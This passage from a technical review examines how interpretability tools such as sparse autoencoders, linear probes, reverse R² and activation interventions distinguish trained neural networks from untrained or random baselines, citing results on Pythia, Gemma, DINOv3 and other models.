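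The best sign of learning is a feature with high entropy and a good description, and Heap and colleagues found such features only in the trained model. One example from layer 16, with an entropy of 0.414 and a description score of 0.957, seems to fire on house numbers in European addresses. The digits vary, so the network has to use the surrounding words to recognise an address. High entropy alone doesn't make a feature abstract. The noise version has the highest entropy because its features fire on unrelated tokens. In the random versions, the more tokens a feature responded to, the worse its description tended to be.

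Training can lower the average description score. The trained model's six published features from layers 20 to 28 averaged only 0.75, perhaps because late features respond to patterns that are hard to put into words. A network with random weights has few such features. Many of its features respond to a single token and are easy to describe, so the two networks can have similar average scores even though their features are very different.

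### Why random activations look sparse

An autoencoder can find sparse features only if the activations can be written as sparse sums. Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why this might be true of a random network. The text may already have this structure and the random layers preserve it, or the random layers may strengthen or even create it.

Both ideas rely on superposition, which means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and using only a few at a time. Suppose the input is *x* = *Dz* + noise, where *z* is a long list of feature strengths, mostly zero, and the columns of *D* are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives

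*Wx* = (*WD*)*z* + *W* · noise.

The directions change from *D* to *WD*, but the same sparse list *z* describes the input, so a random linear layer preserves superposition. This argument does not cover nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues tested those by simulation.

One experiment superposed 512 features in 256-dimensional vectors, with about five features active at a time, and passed the vectors through a small random network with a ReLU. Autoencoders were trained on the vectors before and after the network, and on Gaussian noise with matching mean and spread that went through the same steps. Before the network, the autoencoders could describe the superposed vectors much more sparsely than the noise. Afterwards the difference was small, because the noise had also become fairly easy to describe sparsely. Word vectors trained on real text also became easier to describe sparsely after passing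 through a random network.

The simulations support both explanations, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more in transformers. There is no reason to expect sparsity that a random network creates from noise to correspond to anything we can name, so the first explanation accounts for the description scores more easily, with tokens as the features that the random layers preserve. Testing this directly would require a sixth version of Pythia, with random weights and noise as its input.

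### Randomising the dictionary instead

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder. Their baselines test whether the dictionary learned anything from the activations, whereas Heap and colleagues tested whether the dictionary needs a trained network to score well.

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder decides which entries are active for a given activation vector and how strongly, and the decoder holds the direction that each entry adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted kinds:

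- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay random and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** the patterns that activate each entry stay random, while the directions and the activation thresholds can change.

Most of the tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2, a model with two billion parameters, and a dictionary of 73,728 entries. The headline result is that the restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on descriptions, compared with 0.90 for full training, 0.69 against 0.72 on predicting labelled concepts from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts. The last two figures come from different baselines, as the full results for one type of autoencoder show:

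| Autoencoder | Variation explained | Labelled concepts, one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

None of the three baselines matched full training on everything. The frozen encoder did badly on descriptions too, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the tests on another layer of Gemma and on a Llama model. With three training runs of each autoencoder, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on labelled concepts, and 20 of 30 on editing. The gaps are often small, but the claim that the baselines match trained autoencoders is too strong.

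The editing test replaces some of a word's features with those of another word. A good edit might make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing would get about 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second, for a score of 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is not much better. In the other Gemma layer and in Llama, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the close results there are weak evidence about either kind of dictionary.

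The soft-frozen decoder was the strongest baseline overall, but it is also the least random. It can learn a good deal because a direction can become useful without matching a concept exactly. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given concept's direction has almost no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any random starting point, but a permitted direction can still move well towards the concept. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction *r* is nearly perpendicular to any given concept direction *c*. The vector 0.8*r* + 0.6*c* satisfies the restriction and has a similarity of 0.6 to the concept, while two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Under a stricter limit of 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31, the score on labelled concepts fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

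The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner test, and its 0.69 on labelled concepts is a reason to be cautious about that score. The test uses whichever feature best separates the examples, and with 73,728 to choose from, some will correlate with the concept by chance. But these features came from a trained language model, and if training makes a concept easy to separate, many directions will correlate with it, including random ones. The result gives no reason to think that a random language model would also score 0.69. Neither Heap and colleagues nor Korznikov and colleagues ran the labelled-concept test on one.

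### When the true features are known

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether autoencoders find the right features in artificial data where those features are known. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. The autoencoders had the correct number of entries, 3,200, and the correct level of sparsity.

When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. One of them recovered only three. The fourth type, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active entries for each input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among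 the most common.

In Heap and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, autoencoders recovered the true features almost perfectly when the pressure towards sparsity was right. Their problem was much easier, with two features per dimension instead of 32. Good reconstruction is therefore not enough to show that a dictionary has found the features a network uses, whether or not the network is trained. TopK also lost its advantage on real activations, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one.

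### Studies that found a clear difference

Three other experiments seem to contradict the finding that trained and random Pythia models get similar scores. Heap and colleagues cite one of them, by Bricken and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic, as evidence that description scores distinguish trained single-layer transformers from random ones. But its details agree with the Pythia results better than that citation suggests.

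Bricken and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of their trained transformer and trained an autoencoder on the result. A language model then wrote and tested descriptions of the features. Features from the shuffled transformer had a higher median score than those from the trained one. Some of the shuffled transformer's features fired on one token and were very easy to describe. The rest scored about as badly as single neurons, and worse than the trained transformer's features that responded to several tokens.

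Other tests in the same experiment did favour the trained transformer. A person who rated features without knowing which network they came from rated the trained transformer's features higher. These ratings also took into account whether a feature made suitable next tokens more likely. An automatic version of that check had a language model use a feature's description to judge which tokens the feature should promote. Its median accuracy was 74% for the trained transformer and 50%, or chance, for the one with shuffled weights. A feature for the word "file" is easy to describe in either network, but with shuffled weights it cannot have a sensible effect on the next word.

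The second experiment is on chess. Heap and colleagues report that Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found considerably more meaningful structure when they applied autoencoders to trained chess transformers than to random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs because its concepts are rare and line up with particular words, while a useful chess concept such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others, need not be rare. Another, simpler reason may be that a concept such as "there is a knight on f3" depends on the state of the board, which a network that reads a list of moves has to work out, as Othello-GPT does. A feature that recognises only the knight's move to f3 is not enough, because the knight may since have moved away or been captured.

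The third is *The Signs Were Always There*, which uses no autoencoder, only whether each activation dimension is positive or negative. For a concept such as "animal", the researchers take about 50 animal words and compare how often a dimension is positive for those words and for the rest of the vocabulary. A dimension counts if the two rates differ by at least 50 percentage points, for example 80% and 30%. This corresponds to the 0.75 threshold that no concept reached in the untrained Qwen or Gemma.

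The average scores of those two untrained models, about 0.6, overstate how well their dimensions match the concepts. Each concept's score comes from the best of thousands of dimensions, so it will be above 0.5 even for a meaningless list of words. In the trained models, random lists of 50 tokens reached 0.63 to 0.65 at the 95th percentile.

The study also includes a search without labels, which starts from one token, collects others with similar patterns of signs and divides them into groups. Starting from "France", for example, it finds one group with words for Paris and another with countries such as Spain and Italy. In the trained models, the search found between 37,000 and 682,000 concepts, depending on the model and where the researchers looked. In the untrained models, it found 0 out of 200 for Qwen and Gemma and 1 out of 200 for Mistral. That one concept grouped "widely", "itched",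 "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding".

A concept in this study is a pattern that several different tokens share, so the one-token features that did so well in Pythia cannot count. The tests that favoured training have this in common:

| Test | Can a one-token feature do well? | Trained compared with random |
|---|---|---|
| Description scores, Heap and colleagues | Yes | Similar in large models |
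| Description scores, Bricken and colleagues | Yes | Random had the higher median |
| Effect on the next token, Bricken and colleagues | Only if the effect makes sense | 74% against 50% |
| Structure in chess games | Probably not | Trained considerably better |
| Shared patterns of signs | No | Tens of thousands of concepts or more, against at most one in a much smaller test |

The last row may overstate how much the transformer's layers contribute. Gemma's trained embeddings yielded 480,798 concepts before any layer had processed them, more than the 422,645 found at layer 26. The untrained controls had random weights throughout, so "France" and "Spain" started out with unrelated vectors. The study did not include a model with trained embeddings and random layers, like one of the Pythia versions. Such a model might keep many of these concepts.

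Model size explains less of the disagreement than the choice of test. Heap and colleagues found a wider gap between trained and random models at 70 million parameters than at 6.9 billion, and they note that Bricken and colleagues' transformer was also small. But the automatic description scores were no higher for the trained version of that transformer than for the random one. The gap in small Pythia models may come from the size of the dictionary, which grew with the model. The smallest model's dictionary had 32,768 entries, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary, while the largest had 262,144, enough for several entries per token. But when Heap and colleagues varied the dictionary size within a single model, the description scores hardly changed, so the effect of model size remains unexplained.

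## If both networks can be decoded, what still tells them apart?

A probe uses only the parts of the activations that help it, so a trained and an untrained network can give similar probe scores even if most of their activity has little in common. Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further tests for such cases. Interventions, which change the activations and record the effect on the output, test whether the network uses the information the probe decodes.

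### When concepts dominate the activations

Suppose a set of images varies in *k* known ways, such as the positions of the objects in them. Kutluozen and colleagues call a network a linear world model of these *k* concepts if its activations for an image *x* have the form

*f*(*x*) = *Wz*(*x*) + *μ* + *e*(*x*).

Here *z* lists the concepts' values, rescaled to be uncorrelated with variance 1, and *W* and *μ* are fixed. The remainder *e* is uncorrelated with *z* and has at most σ² times the variance of *Wz*. If σ² is 0.1, the concepts account for at least 91% of the activations' variance.

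A linear probe can succeed with far less, as a result about random features shows. In Kutluozen and colleagues' version, *kK*²*B*²/(εδ) random features are enough for some linear probe to recover all *k* concepts with a total mean squared error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. *K* limits the size of the features, and *B* limits how complicated each concept is, as measured by the kernel. Nothing in the formula depends on training, although it gives no usable width for a concept such as "striped" because nobody knows that concept's *B*.

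### Three tests beyond decoding

An ordinary probe predicts the concepts from the activations, and its score is the forward *R*². The first new test runs the regression the other way and predicts the activations from the concepts:

reverse *R*² = 1 − E‖*f*(*x*) − *f̂*(*x*)‖² / E‖*f*(*x*) − *f̄*‖²,

where *f̂* is the best linear prediction from the concepts and *f̄* is the average activation vector. Imagine ten activations with equal variance, two of which equal two concepts exactly while the other eight are uncorrelated with both. A probe reads the concepts perfectly, so the forward *R*² is 1, but the reverse *R*² is only 0.2. With 198 unrelated activations instead of eight, it would be 0.01.

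The idea comes from neuroscience. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) compared vision networks with neurons in macaque monkeys. The best networks predicted about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, but the neurons could not predict many of the networks' units. Between two monkeys, prediction worked about equally well in both directions. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the units that matched the brain were better at predicting behaviour.

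The reverse *R*² has a ceiling. A few concepts can explain only a few dimensions of the activations, however well the network represents them. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal components, which are the activations' directions of greatest variance in descending order, and *r* is the number of independent concept values, then

reverse *R*² ≤ (λ₁ + … + λᵣ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d).

Dividing by this ceiling makes networks with different spreads of variance easier to compare.

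The second test, spectral concentration, measures how much the leading components depend on the concepts. It rescales the first *r* components to equal variance and averages the share of each one's variance that a linear function of the concepts explains. If one component with very large variance depends on the concepts and the next eleven do not, the reverse *R*² can be high while spectral concentration is low.

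The third is transfer to new conditions. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* gives an example with red and blue triangles and circles. Researchers train a classifier to tell triangles from circles using only the red shapes, then test it on the blue ones. The classifier succeeds if the network represents shape the same way for both colours.

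These tests can rule out a linear world model of the chosen concepts when scores are low, but they cannot prove that one exists.

### Where the answer is known

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the tests on a simulation with two hidden coordinates. They turned each pair of coordinates into 256 random waves and fed these to a small ReLU network. They left some networks with their random weights and trained others to output the coordinates through a linear readout, with or without weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

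By a width of about 100, the forward *R*² was close to 1 for the random networks too. These are the results at a width of 1,024:

| Network | Forward *R*² | Reverse *R*² | Variance in the two leading components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 1 | about 0.2 | 25% |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | 80% |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 99.6% |

Weight decay penalises the large readout weights needed to read a coordinate from a low-variance direction, so it favours networks that put the coordinates in high-variance directions. Both trained networks had learned the task perfectly, so a reverse *R*² of 0.78 instead of 0.99 reflects a difference in how they were trained.

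Kutluozen and colleagues had expected the random networks' reverse *R*² to approach zero as width increased, and they attribute the plateau near 0.2 to finite width. But the two coordinates already explain 24.5% of the variance of the 256 input waves, so a simpler explanation may be that the random networks preserve most of that.

The other two tests were less effective at distinguishing trained networks from random ones. Spectral concentration in the random networks rose from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at a width of 1,024. In the transfer test, probes were trained on points near the centre and tested on points further out, and wide random networks did nearly as well as trained ones.

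### DINOv3 and the cartoon scenes

The main experiment on a real network used DINOv3, a vision transformer that Meta trained on unlabelled images. Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles. Every scene had four people, plus a dolphin and a turtle in one style or two horses in the other. The concepts were the 12 coordinates that set the six figures' positions. The table gives measures averaged over the two styles for the network's summary vector and, where available, for small versions of the images.

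| Measure | Trained | Untrained | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward *R*², fixed penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 | – |
| Forward *R*², tuned penalty | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.995 |
| Reverse *R*² | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Reverse *R*² as a share of its ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 | – |
| Correlation after a change of style | 0.46 | 0.10 | – |

The first two rows differ only in the probe's penalty on large weights. The untrained network's activations have 14 to 29 times less variance than the trained network's, so a probe needs larger weights to use them. Using the same penalty for both networks therefore restricts the untrained network's probe more, which makes the comparison unfair. When the penalty was chosen separately for each network, the gain from training fell from 0.55 to 0.25.

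Training made the most difference for small objects. With the fixed penalty, the untrained network's forward *R*² was 0.41 for the people and 0.17 for the smaller animals, while the trained network's two scores were almost equal. In an earlier test with drawings of a single face, the untrained network matched the trained one on the face's position, size and skin colour, but its *R*² on the eyes and mouth was at most 0.23, compared with 0.67 to 0.99 for the trained network. These results fit the theory of random projections, whose guarantee is weaker for concepts that depend on only a small part of the image.

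The gap in reverse *R*² is proportionally much wider than the gap in forward *R*². With the fixed penalty, it was 0.18 against 0.02. In the trained network, 17 principal components captured 90% of the variance that the concepts could predict, compared with 55 to 59 components in five untrained versions.

Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that DINOv3 lies between a random network and a linear world model. However, the raw pixels gave better forward scores than DINOv3, almost the same reverse *R*² and a higher share of the ceiling. The untrained network's reverse *R*² is therefore low partly because random transformer layers obscure positions that are easy to read from the image. Training may have preserved information about position as much as it added to it.

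The transfer test has no pixel baseline, but a network is less likely to score well on it by copying its input, because the colours and shapes change with the style. With a fixed penalty and activations averaged over image patches, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. Kutluozen and colleagues call the contribution of training style-invariant because the gap between the networks stayed about the same size. The trained network's representation is not itself style-invariant, since its correlation fell about as much as the untrained network's.

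Correlation also doesn't measure errors of scale. Without correction, the transferred probes had an *R*² far below zero. After the researchers rescaled the predictions using half of the images in the new style, the trained network's *R*² was 0.16 when transferred one way and 0.31 the other way, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for the untrained network. So the trained network's directions transfer better, though they still lose much of their accuracy.

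### Other encoders and real photographs

Each cell in this table gives the trained network's score followed by the untrained network's, again for the cartoon scenes. DINOv2 is an earlier version of DINOv3. DeiT learned from labelled images, and CLIP from captioned images.

| Network | Forward *R*² | Reverse *R*² | Correlation after a change of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
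| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

Training raised the reverse *R*² in every network, but it made almost no difference to transfer in CLIP, and the untrained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, transferred better than the trained one. Kutluozen and colleagues leave ResNet-50 out of their overall counts because they did not calibrate the untrained version's normalisation layers.

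The larger DINOv3 had better probe scores than the smaller one but a lower reverse *R*². A larger network may represent many more things, which leaves a smaller share of its variance for any 12 of them. So a lower reverse *R*² does not show that a network represents these concepts less well.

On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels, the trained DINOv3 and CLIP reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling, while the untrained versions reached 7% to 11%. Spectral concentration was 0.15 to 0.17 for the trained networks and 0.02 to 0.03 for the untrained ones. This is good evidence that the gap is not limited to cartoons.

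### When the untrained network scores higher

On three standard datasets of simple images, the untrained network often had a higher reverse *R*² than the trained one. dSprites has white shapes on a black background, 3D Shapes has single coloured objects in a plain room, and MPI3D has objects on a robot arm. Each cell again lists the trained network's value first.

| Images | Network | Forward *R*² | Reverse *R*² | Share of ceiling |
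|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | DINOv3 | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| | CLIP | 0.30 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.25 / 0.20 |
| 3D Shapes | DINOv3 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| | CLIP | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.25 / 0.91 |
| MPI3D | DINOv3 | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |
| | CLIP | 0.76 / 0.51 | 0.14 / 0.09 | 0.41 / 0.09 |

In such simple images, a few properties such as colour, size and position account for most of the differences between pixels. On 3D Shapes, the raw pixels have a reverse *R*² of 0.84, so an untrained network whose output stays close to its input will score highly without having learned anything. Most of the untrained networks also had nearly all their variance in a few dimensions, which raised their ceilings. Dividing by the ceiling reversed the order for DINOv3 on MPI3D but not on the other two collections.

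The result can also depend on how researchers encode the concepts. For DINOv3 on 3D Shapes, the untrained network led by 0.559 when the regression used the sine and cosine of an angle for cyclic properties, but the trained network led by 0.075 when it used plain numbers. The choice of encoding changed which network led in two of the six comparisons.

### Variance is not importance

Reverse *R*² and spectral concentration give low scores to a concept that is rare or lies along a low-variance direction, even though the network may still depend on it.

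Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that learned two yes-or-no functions of its input, an easy linear one and a hard nonlinear one. It computed both perfectly on new inputs, but the easy function explained more than 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%. The difference shrank when the network learned the hard function first. The original study, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), made the two functions statistically independent, so the network could not have substituted one for the other.

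This bias is a problem for comparisons with untrained networks. In Othello and chess, training raised probe scores most for concepts that take many steps to compute, such as the colour of a disc or a threat of checkmate. A variance-based test is likely to give those concepts the least weight, so a low reverse *R*² is not a good reason to dismiss a large gain in forward decoding.

Comparing how many units each network needs can partly tell them apart. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) predicted the responses of neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, from a limited number of a network's units. An untrained network predicted them nearly as well as a trained one only when the regression could combine hundreds of units.

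### Does the network use the direction?

An intervention can show that a network uses a concept, which none of these measures can do. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) gave Llama-2-7B prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and trained probes to predict the year of birth. It then replaced the activations' component along the probe's direction with its value for another person. If the model uses that direction, its predicted decade should move towards the other person's decade of birth.

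An ordinary least-squares probe had the lowest error on its training examples, but intervening with it left the prediction error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A ridge probe, which penalises large weights, reduced the prediction error to 7.1.

The reason is visible in the formula for the weight that a probe gives to one principal component:

*w* = cov / (σ² + λ/*n*),

where cov is the component's covariance with the target, σ² its variance, λ the penalty and *n* the number of examples. Without a penalty, dividing by a tiny variance turns a chance covariance into a large weight. With 10,000 examples and a target of variance 1, chance typically gives a weight of about 0.01 to a component with standard deviation 1, but about 1 to a component with standard deviation 0.01. Setting λ/*n* to 0.01 cuts the second weight to about 0.01.

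Testing on held-out examples does not always reveal the problem. In a small transformer, the least-squares probe's held-out error was less than a tenth of the ridge probe's, but it had virtually no effect on the output. Measuring variance cannot replace the intervention either. The ridge direction that worked in Llama had a variance of 3.83, while the largest principal component, which the probe mostly ignored, had a variance of 25,570.

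A direction or layer can also strongly affect a network's output while being hard to decode. Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer that counts objects in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. In the last layers, a probe could read the count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those patches' activations between images did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes were less accurate on the same patches, but swapping their activations could change the answer from one to two.

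*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found a similar mismatch in Qwen3-VL-8B when probing whether a prompt was a navigation or a Boolean logic problem. A single random direction averaged 82.5% accuracy, while the direction with a very strong effect on the output gave 54.0%, barely better than guessing.

### What an untrained network can control for

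An untrained network has activations to probe but no competent behaviour for an intervention to change. Before training, Llama cannot predict anyone's decade of birth, so an intervention's failure to move that prediction from the 1920s to the 1980s would be no evidence about the direction used. A better control for a fixed direction is a random direction in the same trained network. *CausalGym* (2024) tested both probe directions and random directions on grammatical tasks in Pythia models. In the models with at least 410 million parameters, probe directions changed the log odds of the two possible answers by 3.4 to 3.7 on average, and random directions changed them by at most 0.05.

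An untrained network is more useful when researchers search for a direction that has the desired effect, because a powerful search may create the effect it is supposed to find. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) tested one such method, distributed alignment search, on frozen random networks that did no better than guessing. The search failed when the hidden layer was small, but began to succeed when the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, because a wider layer contains more random mechanisms to choose from.

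*CausalGym* also found effects with this search in an untrained Pythia model. As a second control, it used the methods to produce arbitrary words, with "dog" and "give" in place of "he" and "she". In the largest model, the search had an average effect of 9.95 on the real answers, but 2.48 after subtracting its effect on the arbitrary ones. The subtraction did not reduce the effect of probe directions, so much of the search's apparent advantage came from its flexibility.

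More flexible maps make the two networks harder to tell apart. With such maps, Sutter and colleagues obtained the desired changes more than 80% of the time in a small random network, and could fit their algorithm to trained Pythia models that were too small to do the task. Linear maps worked almost perfectly only in a fully trained model that could do the task.

If intervening on a fixed direction changes a trained network's answers in the right way, training must have built at least the connection between that direction and the output. The information along the direction may still come straight from the input. For example, a probe can detect the word "not" in a network with random weights, but only a trained network can use that word to change its answer correctly.

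## Which untrained network is the right comparison, and how should the difference be read?

The gain from training depends on how researchers build the untrained network and how they probe it. For example, when Kutluozen and colleagues tuned the probe's penalty separately for each network, DINOv3's gain on the cartoon scenes fell by more than half. Most shortcuts put the untrained network at a disadvantage, which inflates the gain.

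### Drawing the random weights

With fresh initialisation, researchers draw new weights from the distribution used before the network's first training step. The gain over this baseline then includes the effect of everything training changed, including the overall size of the weights. In a transformer, size alone can greatly change how attention behaves. An attention head scores words by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Suppose a random head gives two words scores that differ by 0.05. Softmax turns these scores into attention weights with a ratio of about 1.05, so the head nearly averages the two words. If the weights that produce the queries and keys were both ten times larger, the scores would be 100 times larger, so the difference would be 5 and the ratio about 148. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, used this tenfold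 scaling to get more varied attention patterns from random transformers.

A freshly initialised transformer may score badly partly because its attention hardly distinguishes one word from another. A resampled network has random weights on the same scale as the trained ones, so the trained network's gain over it better reflects the pattern of the trained weights. Shuffling the trained weights within each matrix is similar but also keeps any unusually large values. The two methods should give nearly the same result if the trained weights are normally distributed, and an inspection cited in *PhysSAE* found that those of physics networks roughly are. Neither method preserves differences between units, so if training had switched off half of a layer's units by shrinking their weights, both methods would switch them back on.

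A trained network's gain over a random baseline is usually smaller when the baseline keeps the trained embeddings. In Acs and colleagues' tests of multilingual BERT, the average gain was 23.4 points over a fully random network but 16.9 points over random layers with trained embeddings. Another option in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to randomise a single block of layers and leave the rest as trained, which tests whether that block matters.

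For each equation, *PhysSAE* uses five untrained networks and 15 networks trained on other equations as baselines. The second group controls for skills that training on any equation may teach, such as representing steep or curved functions. In a network that had learned to solve Burgers' equation, which describes shock waves in a simple fluid, a linear probe explained 66% of the variation in the diffusion term, which represents viscosity. The probe scored below 8% on 95% of the comparison networks. The 15 trained networks are three versions for each of five equations, so they provide less independent evidence than 15 unrelated networks would, but such a wide gap is still unlikely to be due to chance.

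### How many networks, and which probe?

A single random network can be unusually good or bad. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore compares the trained network with *B* random ones and computes

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1).

If three out of 100 random networks match the trained one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. The lowest possible *p* is 0.5 with one random network, 0.17 with five, and 0.048 with twenty, however far the trained network is ahead. A large gap over five random networks with almost identical scores is still convincing, but the evidence comes from the small spread of their scores, not from this test.

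Testing many layers requires a correction for multiple comparisons. With 12 layers and an overall error rate of 5%, a standard correction requires *p* to be at most 0.0042 for each layer, which takes at least 239 random networks. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network needs fewer random networks, and it is fair because each best layer is chosen from the same number of layers.

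The probe is another source of variation. Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, retrained each probe 50 times and treated two averages as different only if their 99% confidence intervals did not overlap. When they replaced sentence vectors with random ones, they kept the number of dimensions the same so that the probe could not benefit from extra dimensions. An untrained copy of a network automatically has the same width as the trained one, but an input baseline may be too narrow, as the average of word vectors was in early comparisons with InferSent.

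Completely random vectors scored 0.50 in these tests, which is chance. They are no substitute for an untrained network because they don't depend on the input. Random vectors that kept only the lengths of the original GloVe vectors did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.548 for predicting how many words a sentence has, so the length of an activation vector can carry information. Researchers who rescale activations to make one penalty suit both networks should not give every vector the same length, which would remove this information. Tuning the penalty separately for each network, as *PhysSAE* does over a range from 0.001 to 1,000, avoids the problem.

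### The normalised gain

Raw gains are hard to compare between concepts. If an untrained network already scores 95%, training can add only 5 points. The normalised gain allows for this:

normalised gain = (trained − untrained) / (1 − untrained).

For accuracy, this is the share of the untrained network's errors that training removed. For *R*², it is the share of the unexplained variation.

Training raised the hidden-layer probe's accuracy on the state of Othello tiles from 0.738 to 0.983 at the seventh layer, a normalised gain of 0.245/0.262, or 0.94. For drug-likeness in SynFlowNet, training raised *R*² only from 0.581 to 0.586, a normalised gain of 0.005/0.419, or 0.01.

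Normalising can also make the result less sensitive to the number of training labels. When Zhang and Bowman cut the supertag labels to 1%, the raw gain rose from 7.7 points to 21.9, but the normalised gain rose only from 0.53 to 0.58. For parts of speech, though, the normalised gain rose from 0.52 to 0.80, so testing several training set sizes is still worthwhile.

When the untrained network scores near the ceiling, the normalised gain can be badly misleading because its denominator is tiny. The untrained LSTM scored 96.3% on parts of speech, and ELMo's two layers scored 97.2% and 96.6%. Their normalised gains are 0.24 and 0.08, so a difference of 0.6 points makes one layer look three times as good as the other. On the 3D Shapes images, CLIP's *R*² was 0.96 when trained and 0.97 when untrained, so the normalised gain was −0.33. Since both scores are rounded, the true value could be anywhere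 between 0 and −0.8.

The formula also takes 100% as the highest possible score. If 2% of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect representation scores only about 98%. If the untrained network scores 96%, the normalised gain can then be at most about 0.5. A linear probe that cannot express the concept's formula also lowers the highest possible score, as probably happened with drug-likeness. Researchers should therefore report the two raw scores as well.

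### Early checkpoints and random labels

An early checkpoint of the same network can show when a concept became decodable. According to Barez and colleagues, language models learn simple word statistics first, then linguistic knowledge, then factual knowledge. A network may therefore show almost no gain over an early checkpoint for parts of speech, even though it learned a great deal about them before that checkpoint. Researchers need to fit a new probe at each checkpoint because the directions that represent a concept change during training.

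A network trained on random labels can be a weaker or a much stronger baseline than an untrained one. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In some runs they gave every photograph a random label, and in some they altered the photographs at each step by cropping, recolouring, flipping or blending them. They then classified each test image by the true labels of the 20 training images with the most similar activations.

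| Training | Accuracy (%) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 0 |
| Random labels | 12.4 | −0.47 |
| Random labels, altered images | 76.2 | 0.60 |
| True labels | 83.6 | 0.72 |
| True labels, altered images | 91.3 | 0.85 |

Training a network to memorise random labels for unaltered photographs destroyed most of the useful similarity that random weights had preserved, especially in the later layers. A linear probe might have recovered more, because it can use directions that contribute little to the distance between activations.

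When the photographs were altered, there were too many versions to memorise separately, so the network had to learn what different versions of the same photograph have in common. This also helped it separate the real categories, giving 70% of the improvement that true labels gave with the same alterations. Training with true labels gains 50.7 points over the untrained network, which measures the value of training as a whole, and 15.1 points over this network, which measures the value of correct labels.

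### Useful structure without training

One objection to the untrained baseline is that people chose the architecture because it works. *Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2017) showed how much an architecture can contribute by restoring damaged photographs with a convolutional network that had not learned from any other images.

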